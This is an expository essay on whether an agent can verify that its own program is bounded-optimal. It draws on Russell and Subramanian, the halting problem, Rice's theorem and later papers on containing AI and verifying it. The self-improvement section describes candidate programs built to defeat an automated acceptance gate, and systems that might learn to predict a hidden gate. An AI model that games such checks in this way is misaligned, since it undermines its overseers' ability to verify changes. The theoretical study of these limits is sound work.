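# Can an agent verify that its own program is optimal for its hardware?

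## The question and the ideas it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them. A computer agent consists of a machine and a program that runs on it. A machine with fixed speed and memory can run only a limited set of programs, and some of them do the agent's task better than others. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program the machine can run would do better. Whether an agent can verify this about its own program, on its own machine, is a question about both rational agents and what programs can compute about programs.

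In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) imagine a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory that plays chess under tournament rules against a population of human grandmasters. Eight megabytes are 2^26 bits, and each bit is 0 or 1, so they count 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million decimal digits. Most of these programs never make a legal move, but each has some expected score against the grandmasters. Because there are finitely many programs, at least one has the highest expected score and is therefore the best that this computer could run. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify such a program.

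Suppose the computer already runs a good chess program. That program might be the best one, or tied for best. The argument above can't be used to find out, because it shows only that a best program exists, just as we can know that a country has a tallest inhabitant without measuring anybody. The agent would have to check its program using only the computer on which it plays.

### What "the best program" means

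The definition starts from behaviour. At each tick of a clock, the agent receives a *percept*, which is whatever its sensors deliver, and produces an action. An *agent function* f maps the sequence of percepts up to time t to the action at time t. It is like an enormous table that lists the actions but not how to compute them. Some entries may be null actions, where the agent does nothing at that tick because it is still working on its move. Timing is therefore part of the function, so two chess agents that make the same knight move, one at tick 50 and the other at tick 5,000, have different agent functions.

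An *environment* consists of a set of states with a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a rule that gives the agent's percept in each state. Russell and Subramanian assume that environments are deterministic to simplify the notation, and say that their results depend little on this assumption.

The *architecture* M is the machine. Formally it is a fixed interpreter that runs a program for one tick:

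M : L_M × I × O → I × A

Here O is the set of percepts, A the set of actions and I the set of the program's possible internal states. L_M is the finite set of programs that M can run. At each tick M takes the program, its current internal state and the current percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. A real machine executes only a finite number of instructions per tick, so a slow program will often have no action ready, and the action for that tick may then be null.

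Running a program l on M, against every possible sequence of percepts, fixes exactly one agent function, written Agent(l, M). The agent functions that arise in this way are the *feasible* ones:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Feasibility is a much stricter condition than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output. It is feasible on M if some program on M returns the right output at the right time. For example, a program that searches chess to the end from every position computes the best move, but it doesn't account for the clock, and on a personal computer it would lose on time long before it found one.

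To compare programs one needs a score. A *utility function* U assigns a number to a complete history of the environment, which for chess could be the points won. Whoever sets the task supplies U; the agent's program may contain a copy of it but need not. Russell and Subramanian call an environment together with a utility function a *task environment*. Since a designer seldom knows exactly what the agent will meet, let E be a set of environments in which each member e has a probability p(e). The value of a program is then its expected utility:

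V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) · U(the history that Agent(l, M) produces in e), summed over all e in E

A bounded-optimal program is one that maximises this value over the programs the machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all l in L_M

An optimal program l_opt satisfies V(l_opt, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every l in L_M. If several programs tie for the highest value, each is optimal.

This makes optimality relative to the machine and the task. If the computer were twice as fast, a deeper search might fit into the time allowed, and the program that was optimal before might no longer be. If the opponents were beginners instead of grandmasters, a program that sets simple traps might do best. The comparison also covers every program in L_M, including those nobody has thought of writing. Beating every rival anyone has built is therefore good evidence for a chess program, but it does not prove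 that the program is optimal.

It also follows that an agent needs more than its own text to check itself. It needs some description of M, of the environments and their probabilities, and of U. An ordinary chess program contains very little of this. It might have a table of piece values and some code for managing the clock, which its author tuned with grandmasters in mind, but it can play well without containing the author's reasons for those choices.

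### Why the standard applies to programs

Bounded optimality arose to replace older standards that require too much, or the wrong thing. *Perfect rationality*, the classical notion in economics and philosophy, requires an agent to always take the action with the highest expected utility given its percepts so far. In the notation above, a perfectly rational agent has the function f_opt that maximises V over all agent functions, whether or not M, or any other machine, could implement them. Computing expected utilities takes time, so f_opt is usually outside Feasible(M).

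*Calculative rationality* requires only that the agent eventually return the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10^50 times too long to choose a move, by Russell and Subramanian's figure. *Metalevel rationality*, which I. J. Good called "type II" rationality in 1971, accounts for the resources used in thinking. It requires the best combination of computation and action for each decision. But choosing what to compute is also a computation, and often a harder one than the original decision.

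Bounded optimality requires only that the program as a whole do at least as well as any other program would on that machine. It puts no separate requirement on single moves or deliberations. Russell (2017) explains why in *Defining Intelligence*. The question of which action is rational has no answer when the system cannot calculate that action, but one can always ask which configuration of the system would do best on average. He wanted a definition of intelligence that was guaranteed to have a solution, and this one does because L_M is finite.

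The guarantee doesn't cover the work of finding the program, because the standard applies only to the finished program. A designer could spend ten years searching for l_opt on a hundred larger computers and then install it on the small machine, and none of that effort would lower the program's value. An agent that checks its own program has no such outside help, so M must do the work of comparing programs that the definition left to the designer.

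### Turing machines and the halting problem

The study of what programs can find out about programs began before modern computers existed. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract device, now called a *Turing machine*, to make precise what it means to compute something by a fixed method. The machine has a finite number of internal states, an endless tape of squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. Its program is a finite table of rules. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, the table determines which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine stops if it reaches a special halting state.

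Most computer scientists accept that Turing machines, though simple, can compute anything that any fixed method can compute. Turing showed how to build a *universal* machine, which reads the rules of any other machine from its tape and imitates that machine step by step. A program is therefore also text that other programs can take as input.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that the model assumes unlimited memory and time. An architecture M has a fixed amount of both. If no Turing machine can do a job, no computer that anyone could build can do it either, but a job that some Turing machine can do may still be impossible on real hardware, because it could need more memory than one could make from all the atoms in the universe.

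A *decision problem* is a collection of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible input, such as whether a given number is prime or whether a given program halts. The problem is *decidable* if one program halts on every input with the right answer. Any single question is trivially decidable, because one program prints "yes" and halts, another prints "no" and halts, and one of the two is right, even if nobody knows which. A problem is undecidable when no one program answers all its questions correctly, which is possible only if there are infinitely many of them.

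The standard example is the *halting problem*: given the text of a program and an input, does the program ever stop on that input? Suppose that some program H always answered this correctly. Then one could write another program, D, which takes a text x and does the following:

1. Run H to find out whether the program x halts when its input is x itself.
2. If H answers "it halts", loop forever.
3. If H answers "it does not halt", stop.

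Now run D on its own text. If D halts, then H must have answered that it does not halt, and H was wrong. If D loops forever, then H must have answered that it halts, and H was wrong again. Since D is easy to write once H exists, H cannot exist. (Turing's own version concerned machines that print the digits of a number, and asked whether such a machine goes on printing forever. The halting version is the better known one today.)

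This is a *diagonal argument*. It refutes the claim that a program can decide every case by constructing a case that does the opposite of what the program predicts. Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by *reduction*, without a new diagonal argument. The proof shows how to translate every question about halting into a question of the new kind. A program that decided the new problem would then also decide halting, which no program can do.

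### Programs that have their own text

In the proof above, D receives its own text as input. An agent that examines itself has to get its text some other way, which at first seems difficult, because a program that stored a complete copy of itself and instructions for using the copy would be longer than itself.

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the difficulty is only apparent. His *recursion theorem* states that for any program Q with two inputs, there is a program p that does on every input y exactly what Q does on the inputs p and y. A programmer may therefore write "obtain my own text" as a line in any program and use the text like any other data, because some real program behaves as though that line were available.

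The trick is for the program to build its text when it runs, so that it never has to store the whole of it:

1. Let s(a, b) be a simple editing operation. It takes the text of a two-input program a, fills in the text b as the first input, and returns the text of a program that still waits for the second.
2. Let n be the two-input program that, on inputs x and y, forms the text s(x, x) and then runs Q on s(x, x) and y.
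3. Let p be s(n, n).

When p runs on an input y, it runs n on the inputs n and y. By step 2, n forms the text s(n, n), which is p, and then runs Q on p and y, as the theorem requires.

On an actual computer, a program can often do this more simply by reading its own file from the disk. The theorem matters because it shows that any programming language able to express all computations already contains programs that inspect themselves, even if the machine provides no special way to do so. Forbidding programs to read their own files is therefore not enough to avoid a diagonal argument.

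### Decidable and affordable

A problem can be decidable even if solving it would take too long to be practical. For example, dividing a number x by every smaller number in turn is certain to factor it, but this is hopeless even for fairly short numbers, because the number of divisions grows with x, while the number of digits in x grows only with its logarithm. For a prime of 60 binary digits, a machine that did one division per second would need longer than the present age of the universe. A faster machine would help, but each additional binary digit doubles the work.

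Computational complexity theory sorts decidable problems by the time or memory they need as the input grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives definitions of the four classes that matter most here, with n for the length of the input:

- P contains the problems that an ordinary Turing machine can decide in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
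- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a polynomial-time procedure can check.
- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate of that sort.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Logic supplies an example of each of the last three classes. Deciding whether a formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables is in NP, because that assignment is the certificate. Deciding whether the formula is true for every assignment is in coNP, because one failing assignment proves that the answer is "no". The problem is in PSPACE if the question alternates between "some" and "every": is there a value for the first variable such that, for every value of the second, there is a value for the third, and so on, that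 makes the formula true? A game has the same form, since a player asks whether some move works against every reply. Suitably modified versions of Go and chess on boards of growing size are among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

Complexity theorists treat P as the rough boundary of what is feasible in practice. The boundary is useful, although a program that takes n^50 steps runs in polynomial time and is still too slow to use. Every problem in P is in both NP and coNP, and every problem in either of those is in PSPACE. Nearly everyone in the field expects the four classes to be different, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE, so a claim that some PSPACE problem is infeasible generally rests on a conjecture. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it efficiently. An efficient method for one complete problem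 would therefore give an efficient method for the whole class.

### Three questions in one

The question "Can an agent verify that its own program is optimal?" can be read in more than one way, so two people who confidently give opposite answers may be answering different questions.

Someone with the halting problem in mind will probably read the question as asking for a general method. An *optimality checker* is a program that takes the text of another program and answers whether that program is bounded-optimal. Is there an optimality checker that always halts and is right about every program? This is a question about decidability, and its answer may depend on whether only the programs vary, on one fixed machine, or the machines and task environments vary too.

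Someone studying one particular program may not need a general method, only a proof about that program, on its machine and for its task. A *certificate of optimality* would be evidence, checkable by a fixed procedure, that no program in L_M has a higher value. Whether a certificate exists needs separate treatment because a proof can exist for one program even when no method works for all programs. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it halts, but it is easy to prove that a loop counting from one to ten will stop.

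*Self-verification* is the use of an agent's own hardware to establish that its own program is bounded-optimal. Even if a method for doing this exists, it may be impractical on that hardware, as trial division is for long numbers. The chess computer is even more constrained, because the checking routine has to fit into the same 8 megabytes as the chess program, and any checking during a game runs on the same clock.

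## Rice's theorem and what it says about optimal programs

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that extends the undecidability of halting to almost every question about what programs compute. The theorem doesn't apply to optimality, because optimality depends on how fast a program runs as well as on what it computes. However, a direct argument from the halting problem shows that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is optimal, provided that the machine has unlimited memory and the task never ends. Neither result rules out a particular agent knowing that its own program is optimal.

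### The theorem and its proof

A program may return an output for some inputs and run forever on others, so the function it computes is *partial*, meaning it may have no value for some inputs. In computability theory, two programs compute the same function if they halt on the same inputs and return the same outputs there, even if one takes much longer. Every function that a program can compute has infinitely many programs, because a programmer can always add instructions to a program that don't change the function it computes.

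A property of programs is *extensional* if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Returning the square of the input is an extensional property. Having fewer than 100 instructions and halting within a minute are not extensional, because adding instructions can make a program longer or slower without changing the function it computes. A property is *trivial* if every program has it or no program has it.

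Rice's theorem is that every nontrivial extensional property is undecidable. The Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem* gives a version in terms of functions. Number the programs, and let φ_n be the partial function that program n computes. The list φ_0, φ_1, φ_2, ... then includes every partial function that any program can compute. Choose any set C of these functions, and let

A = { n : φ_n is in C }

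If some program can decide which numbers belong to A, then C is either empty or the set of all partial computable functions.

The proof is a reduction from halting. Suppose that a program P decides some nontrivial extensional property, such as squaring the input. Let *loop* be a program that never halts on any input. We can assume that *loop* lacks the property, because otherwise we could work with the opposite property and reverse P's answers. Since the property is nontrivial, some program b has it. Here is how to find out whether a program a halts on an input i:

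1. Write the text of a new program t. On any input j, t runs a on i, throws away the result, and then runs b on j and returns b's output.
2. Run P on the text of t.
3. If P answers "yes", conclude that a halts on i. If P answers "no", conclude that it does not.

If a halts on i, then t always gets past its first stage and does what b does. It computes the same function as b, so it has the property. If a runs forever on i, then t never reaches b on any input. It computes the same function as *loop*, so it lacks the property. The method writes t down but never runs it, so the method always finishes. It would therefore decide halting, which no program can do, and so P cannot exist. (Another proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem to build a program that runs P on its own text and does the opposite of what P answers. The next section deals with programs of that kind.)

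How hard the property is to decide depends on whether *Loop* has it. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives a stronger form of the theorem for sets whose members a program can list. Every nontrivial property of such sets is either at least as hard to decide as halting or at least as hard as not halting. Not halting is harder to confirm, because running a program for long enough will show that it halts if it does, but can never show that it runs forever.

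### Why optimality is not extensional

Two chess programs can choose the same move in every position even though one takes a minute per move and the other takes an hour. They compute the same function from positions to moves, so they have the same extensional properties. But the slow program loses on time under tournament rules. If the fast one is bounded-optimal, the slow one isn't, so bounded optimality is not extensional and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

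*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) proves that Rice's theorem does not apply to a set of Turing machines if every machine in it must finish within some computable time limit, which may grow with the length of the input. The paper calls any set of Turing machines a *trait*. A trait is *semantic* if, for each machine in it, it also contains every other machine that computes the same function, and *syntactic* otherwise. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits. Adding enough useless loops to a machine in a time-limited trait makes it exceed the limit without changing the function it computes. The modified machine is then outside the trait, so the trait is syntactic. The same argument works for memory limits.

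Fox was replying to Alfonseca and colleagues, who had argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no general procedure can decide whether an AI system would harm people. Their definition of a contained machine concerns only its outputs. Fox agrees that Rice's theorem applies to that definition, but he thinks the definition leaves too much out. A machine might write a secret on its tape, where somebody could read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Other traits depend on how long the machine takes. Fox describes a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between driving off a bluff and two kinds of collision. If the bus takes too long to decide, it goes off the bluff, however good its eventual decision would have been.

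Examples like these make it plausible that a moral machine must be reasonably fast. Fox conjectures that this is so, and makes similar conjectures about intelligence and superintelligence. Someone who defined morality purely by the choices a machine eventually makes could reject them. Bounded optimality needs no such conjecture, because its definition already takes computation time into account.

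Fox's argument removes one reason to think these traits undecidable, but it doesn't show that they are decidable. Some syntactic properties are easy to decide. A program can check whether a machine has exactly ten states by counting them. Others are as hard to decide as halting, such as having an even number of characters and halting when started with no input. A program that decided this property would also decide halting, because one can add a blank character to any program of odd length. Fox gives a test that proves some syntactic traits undecidable. A trait passes if it contains at least one machine together with all of that machine's equivalents, and only finitely many machines whose equivalents are not all in the trait. Bounded optimality fails this test wherever delay reduces utility, because every optimal program then has slower equivalents that are not optimal, so the test leaves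 open whether bounded optimality is decidable.

### Theorems that take running time into account

Some properties that mention speed are already extensional. The standard complexity classes, for example, are sets of functions, not programs (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022). Rice's theorem therefore covers the property "some fast program computes the same function as this one" without being extended, but it does not cover "this program is fast".

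Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, showed that the usual proofs of theorems like Rice's establish more than the theorems state. In the reduction above, if a halts on i after 5,000 steps, then t takes about 5,000 steps longer than b on every input. This difference hardly matters on long inputs, so t computes the same function as b in a similar running time. Asperti defines a *complexity clique* as a set of programs that, if it contains a program, also contains every other program with the same function and similar complexity. He proves, under very weak assumptions about the complexity measure, that every decidable clique is trivial. For example, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts lists in time proportional to n log n, where n is the length of the list.

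Moyen and Simonsen (2019), in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, reach similar results by a more general route. They prove a version of the theorem for equivalence classes of programs whose members need not compute the same function, and apply it to time and memory use. Specialists had already proved many of the consequences by harder methods, but with the general theorem each application takes little work.

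These results come closer to bounded optimality but don't reach it, because a fixed delay doesn't change which complexity cliques a program belongs to, though it can matter in a timed chess game. If b is the best chess program for a machine and t is b with a delay of 5,000 steps, the two can belong to all the same cliques and still have different values. Some precise questions about time are decidable. David Gajser has shown that, for one-tape Turing machines, a program can check some time limits but not others.

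### Putting the clock into the function

Another way to apply Rice's theorem is to change what counts as the program's function. The agent function defined earlier includes timing, so the fast and slow chess programs have different agent functions. The value V(l, M, E) depends on the program only through Agent(l, M), so two programs with the same agent function have the same value, and either both are optimal or neither is. Bounded optimality is therefore extensional by this standard.

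But Rice's theorem also assumes that the list of functions includes every partial computable function, and a list of agent functions leaves some out. An agent produces something at every tick, even if only a null action, so its function always has a value. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, raise the same difficulty for robots. A robot endlessly repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and must finish each cycle in finite time. Programs in computability theory have no such cycle and no such time requirement, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove their own results instead of assuming that Rice's theorem applies.

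The proof breaks down because running a takes time. Suppose t runs a on i and then behaves as b. If a halts after 5,000 ticks, t produces null actions for 5,000 ticks before it starts to play. Its agent function therefore differs from b's, so b having a property no longer implies that t has it.

Rice's theorem is false for agent functions. For example, some programs respond to a certain first percept by moving the king's pawn at the first tick, and others don't. This property depends only on the agent function, but anyone can decide whether a program has it by running the machine on that percept for one tick.

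Whether Rice's theorem applies to another kind of computing device depends on how the device's programs correspond to functions. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) uses a general form of the theorem, stated for such correspondences, to prove that every nontrivial extensional property of a certain mathematical model of recurrent neural networks is undecidable. (A recurrent network feeds some of its results back in as input at the next step.) So the theorem can apply to networks as well as to lists of instructions. It may not apply to a system whose programs compute only some of the partial computable functions.

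Mathieu Hoyrup's *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions* (2016) studies restricted programming languages in which every program halts, such as a language whose loops must fix their number of repetitions before they start. Running a program in such a language decides whether it returns 0 on the input 5, although Rice's theorem makes the same question undecidable for programs in general. Hoyrup worked out exactly which properties of the functions these programs compute are decidable. They are all combinations of two basic kinds. One kind fixes the function's values on finitely many inputs, and the other requires every finite part of the function to have a short enough description in the restricted language.

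Just running an agent's program for a while cannot establish whether the agent always acts well in an endless task, because the task has infinitely many periods. This suggests that optimality in such a task might still be undecidable, even for programs that always act on time.

### An agent that watches for another machine to halt

The following derivation confirms this for a very simple task. It assumes an idealised machine M that can run programs of any length and give them as much memory as they need, but executes a fixed number of instructions per tick.

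The task is an endless series of periods. In each period the agent takes either a good action, which earns 1, or a bad action, which earns 0. The earnings of period t have weight 2^(−t), which keeps the total finite. An agent that always takes the good action has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

For any Turing machine x, started on an empty tape, let A_x be the following agent program:

1. Before the first period, record x's starting state, the contents of its tape and the position of its head.
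2. In each period, update the record by simulating one more step of x.
3. If x has not yet halted, take the good action.
4. If x has halted, take the bad action now and in every later period.

If simulating one step of x takes longer than one period, A_x can spread the work over several periods and take the good action in the meantime, so it always acts on time.

The highest value a program can have is 1, which the program that always takes the good action achieves. If x never halts, A_x also has a value of 1. If x halts, A_x takes the good action for only a finite number n of periods, so its value is 1 − 2^(−n), which is less than 1. Therefore, A_x is optimal if and only if x never halts.

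A simple program can write the text of A_x from the text of x. An optimality checker that was right about every A_x would therefore decide whether any given machine halts. Since no program can do this, no such checker exists. The machine M and the task stay the same throughout this argument, and only the agent's program varies.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's proof about robots uses essentially the same construction. Let P be some requirement on a robot's actions, such as obeying the law. They start with a robot program that always satisfies P, and with substitute actions that would sometimes violate it. They then add a simulation of a Turing machine, which advances by 100 steps in each cycle so that the cycle always finishes. The robot behaves lawfully while the simulation runs, and switches to the substitute actions if the simulated machine halts. It always satisfies P exactly if the simulated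 machine never halts. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that no algorithm can tell, for an arbitrary robot with unlimited memory, whether its actions will always satisfy P. The derivation above replaces "always obeys the law" with "always takes the action that earns 1". (They also have a theorem about robots with limited memory, which relies on a robot that consults the checker about itself.)

In Rice's proof, the program t does nothing useful until a halts, and the delay changes its agent function. A_x instead acts properly from the first period and runs the simulation in the background. Its actions in any one period are easy to compute, and one could write A_x in one of the restricted languages that Hoyrup studied, as a program that takes the number of a period and returns the action. Requiring every program to answer on time therefore does not make optimality decidable.

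The argument involves almost no comparison between programs, which is surprising because bounded optimality is defined by comparing them. It is easy to see what the best program for this task does, but nobody can determine in general whether A_x will keep doing it.

A similar argument shows that the difficulty can lie in comparing the agent's program with alternatives. Here the program always presses the left button, and the task environment varies instead. In the environment E_x, the left button always gives a reward of 1. The right button gives 0 until x halts, after which a light comes on and the right button gives 2. The environment simulates x, so the agent needs hardly any memory. Always pressing left is optimal if x never halts, but if x halts, a program that switches to the right button when the light comes on does better. A checker that could decide whether always pressing left is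 optimal in every E_x would again solve the halting problem. So no general method can decide optimality across environments of unlimited complexity, even for one program with obvious behaviour on one small machine.

### What the reduction needs

The argument with A_x requires a task that never ends. If the task ended after 1,000 periods, one could run A_x for 1,000 periods and see whether it ever took the bad action. The argument also doesn't apply to chess under tournament rules, because every game has to end.

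The construction also depends on unlimited memory, because the record of x's tape may grow forever. With a fixed amount of memory, the record could take only finitely many forms, so the simulation would have to halt, run out of space, or return to an earlier configuration and repeat the same cycle forever. A checker could in principle wait to see which happened, though the wait may be very long. A later section covers what the construction shows about finite machines.

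This section's impossibility results also require infinitely many programs for the checker to judge. The personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can run only finitely many, so for one fixed task, a long enough table could list the right answer for each program. None of these results therefore applies to that computer playing chess.

How much the result matters also depends on the utility function. With the weights used above, bad behaviour that starts late reduces the value very little. If A_x takes the good action for 40 periods, its value is already within one part in a trillion of the best possible. So although exact optimality is undecidable here, one can easily decide whether A_x is optimal to within one part in a trillion by running it for 40 periods and checking for a bad action.

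Suppose instead that the utility is the agent's long-run average earnings per period. A_x then has a value of 1 if x never halts and 0 if it does, because finitely many good periods don't affect the long-run average. It is therefore undecidable whether A_x achieves even half of the best possible value. So an approximate standard may make verification possible, but only if the utility function gives little weight to the distant future.

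In both versions, one can discover that A_x is not optimal by watching it until it takes a bad action, but no finite period of watching can prove that it is optimal. An agent therefore cannot confirm its own optimality by keeping a record of its successes, because even after a million good periods, x may still halt in the next one.

### One program and all programs

These theorems all concern large families of programs, but an agent checking itself needs to know only whether one program is optimal for one task on one machine. That question has a single yes-or-no answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. This is true even in the idealised setting where no checker can answer correctly for every A_x.

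An agent may be able to know whether its own program is optimal even if no program can decide this correctly for all programs, because the agent only has to settle one case. Fox gives a similar warning when he introduces Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a single machine that decides whether each function has a property, but it doesn't rule out deciding this for a particular function.

However, the program that prints "yes" provides no evidence for its answer. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and the conjecture went unproved for centuries. Let x be a machine that checks these even numbers in order and halts if it finds a counterexample. The agent A_x is optimal exactly if the conjecture is true. Someone who has neither a proof nor a counterexample has no reason to trust the program that prints "yes" more than the one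 that prints "no". If A_x contained the program that prints "yes", it might report its own optimality correctly, but the report would not be evidence, because the program would print "yes" even if the conjecture were false.

To know that it is optimal, the agent needs either a proof or a method whose answer depends on the facts. Some agents can have a proof. Suppose a program takes the good action in every period and, in the background, writes out an argument that it is optimal. The argument starts with two claims about the program's text: the part that chooses actions always chooses the good one, and the background work can't interfere with that part. The good action earns 1 and no action earns more, so no program has a higher value. The program can use Kleene's construction to obtain its own text and check the two claims. This agent verifies its own optimality even though no general optimality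 checker exists for its machine.

The proof is easy because the program is simple and the task is trivial. No one has a similar proof for a chess program, since nobody knows the best possible expected score against grandmasters. But Rice's theorem does not show that a proof about that particular program is impossible.

### An argument against self-certification

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to agents that judge themselves. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of computation, memory, time and other resources. An agent that counts as generally intelligent under one distribution may not under another. Bounded optimality is also relative to a task and a machine, but Majumdar's definition requires an agent only to meet fixed standards of performance,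 not to be the best possible.

Majumdar argues that whether an agent meets the definition depends only on its behaviour within the budget, and that some agents meet it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, he reasons, no program can decide which agents do. He concludes that an agent with finite resources cannot certify its own general intelligence, and that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly produces better versions of itself, is ill-posed if it relies on such certification.

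The step that invokes Rice's theorem does not work as it stands. The theorem is about all partial computable functions, but Majumdar applies it to a restricted class, agents that respect a resource budget. In some cases that fit his definitions, the conclusion is false. Suppose that the budget allows an agent to run for 1,000 ticks, that it has finitely many possible observations and actions, and, for simplicity, that it never acts at random. It can then receive only finitely many sequences of observations, and there are finitely many ways of responding to them. A program could run the agent on every sequence and look up its responses in a table of the behaviours that meet the definition. The table would be enormous but finite, so the property is decidable.

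If the budget lets agents run forever and use more and more memory, his conclusion may well be true. Someone would still have to prove it by a reduction designed for such agents, like the one with A_x.

Majumdar's conclusion about self-certification also goes further than his formal result. His corollary rules out an internal procedure that gives the right answer "over all admissible agents", but when he discusses its implications, he drops this condition and writes as if no agent could certify itself. The corollary doesn't rule out an agent that can prove something about its own program but can't judge most others.

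The same distinction applies to self-improvement. An agent that rewrites itself does not have to judge every possible successor. It can consider only successors about which it can prove what it needs to know, and reject the rest, including some that would have been better. This procedure is coherent, although the agent may miss large improvements.

Human designers have the same freedom. Fox quotes Russell's remark that we decide what goes into the machines we build, so our task is not to control a finished machine that might as well have come from outer space. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs that robots may run if people want to verify how the robots will behave. Fox adds that designers use less of this freedom than they could because they understand so little of how the most advanced AI systems work.

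## Programs that simulate and judge themselves

The agent A_x in the last section never ran the optimality checker that it defeated. An agent that can run a checker on its own text can make the checker's answer wrong without using the halting problem. This argument requires a machine with enough time and memory to run the checker and still do the task perfectly, but it doesn't require an endless task or unlimited memory.

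### An agent that contradicts its checker

Consider a task with a single decision. The agent can press a good button, which earns 1, or a bad button, which earns 0. For now it can take as long as it likes. Suppose that K is an optimality checker for this task that always halts and is right about every program. Let B be the following agent program:

1. Obtain B's own text, using Kleene's construction.
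2. Run K on that text.
3. If K answers "optimal", press the bad button.
4. If K answers "not optimal", press the good button.

The highest possible value is 1. If K outputs "optimal", B's value is 0, so B is not optimal. If K outputs "not optimal", B's value is 1, so B is optimal. K is wrong in both cases, so no such checker exists.

Anyone can still find out whether B is optimal by running K on B to see which button B will press. A different checker K′ might classify B correctly, because B doesn't call K′. But someone could then write a program B′ that calls K′ and makes it fail in the same way. Every checker therefore fails on some program, though not necessarily the same one.

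### Certifying and searching for improvements

The same construction applies to AI systems that propose changes to their own code. An automated gate, such as a test suite or a model trained to score outputs, accepts or rejects each change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a gate can accept exactly the changes that are improvements. They give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A *certifier* V receives the current program p and a candidate q, and always halts after accepting or rejecting q. It is *sound* if it accepts only candidates that score higher than p, and *complete* if it accepts every candidate that scores higher than p.

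Their Theorem 1 is that no certifier is both sound and complete. For any certifier V, let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q be a program that runs V on p and q, then outputs 0 if V accepts q and 1 if V rejects it. If V accepts q, q outputs 0 and scores no higher than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, q outputs 1 and scores higher than p, so V is not complete.

The only scores are 0 and 1, so a candidate improves on p exactly when it has the highest possible score. A sound and complete certifier for this p would therefore be an optimality checker, and q is the same kind of program as B. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem and that their techniques are classical. But Rice's theorem only rules out a certifier that is always right, while their proof also constructs, for any given certifier, a candidate on which that certifier fails.

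It might seem easier to find one improvement than to judge every candidate. Theorem 2 rules this out too. A *searcher* S receives p and the code of a program that lists proposed replacements. It must always halt, return only proposals from the list that improve on p, and return one whenever the list contains any. Let the list consist of a program q followed by endless copies of p. The program q runs S on p and the code of this list, and outputs 0 if S returns q and 1 otherwise. There are three cases:

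- If S returns q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement.
- If S returns p, it has returned a program that does not improve on p.
- If S returns nothing, then q scores 1 and S has missed it.

S can read the code that generates the list, but this doesn't help because that code also generates the program that runs S and does the opposite.

Theorem 1 holds for other scores too, if the gate always halts, the score is extensional, and some program scores higher than another. The proof also relies on candidates being able to run the gate, however long that takes.

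Extensionality is the most important assumption here, because bounded optimality doesn't satisfy it. When time counts, waiting for the gate may make q worse than p whatever q does afterwards, in which case rejecting q would be correct.

Real gates may use random numbers, keep their workings secret or remember earlier decisions. Moser and colleagues show that none of these features avoids the result:

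- **Randomized gates.** Suppose that a gate flips coins, errs with probability at most 1/3, and halts for every sequence of coin flips. For each candidate it can then use only finitely many sequences. A deterministic program could try them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete certifier, which Theorem 1 rules out.
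- **Hidden gates.** Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for someone to construct q, but q still exists, so the gate is still not right about every candidate. A system that proposes changes might also learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.
- **Stateful gates.** A gate with memory acts as an ordinary certifier in each state it can reach, and Theorem 1 gives a candidate that defeats it in that state. As the gate's state changes, a different candidate may defeat it.

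The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program. The person might still misjudge the candidates.

One could also guarantee that the gate never has to judge a program that depends on its decisions. Moser and colleagues point out that this guarantee blocks their construction. However, it doesn't make optimality decidable in the idealised setting of the last section, because A_x never calls a checker.

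### Adding a clock

A real agent has to act in time. Suppose that the good button earns 1 only if the agent presses it by tick D, and that anything else earns 0. Let t be the number of ticks that K needs on the machine M to judge B, and let c be the number of ticks that B needs for everything else. B can use K's answer in time if

t + c ≤ D

M also needs enough memory for B, which includes the text of K, and for K's working data. If M has enough time and memory, then B is a program in L_M that K is wrong about, and the contradiction returns. A checker that is right about every program in L_M must therefore need too much memory for B to run on M, or take more than D − c ticks to judge B.

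Such checkers exist, but they need other hardware. One example is the table of right answers from the last section. For the chess computer, the table would need an entry for each of the 2^(2^26) programs, but the memory holds only 2^26 bits.

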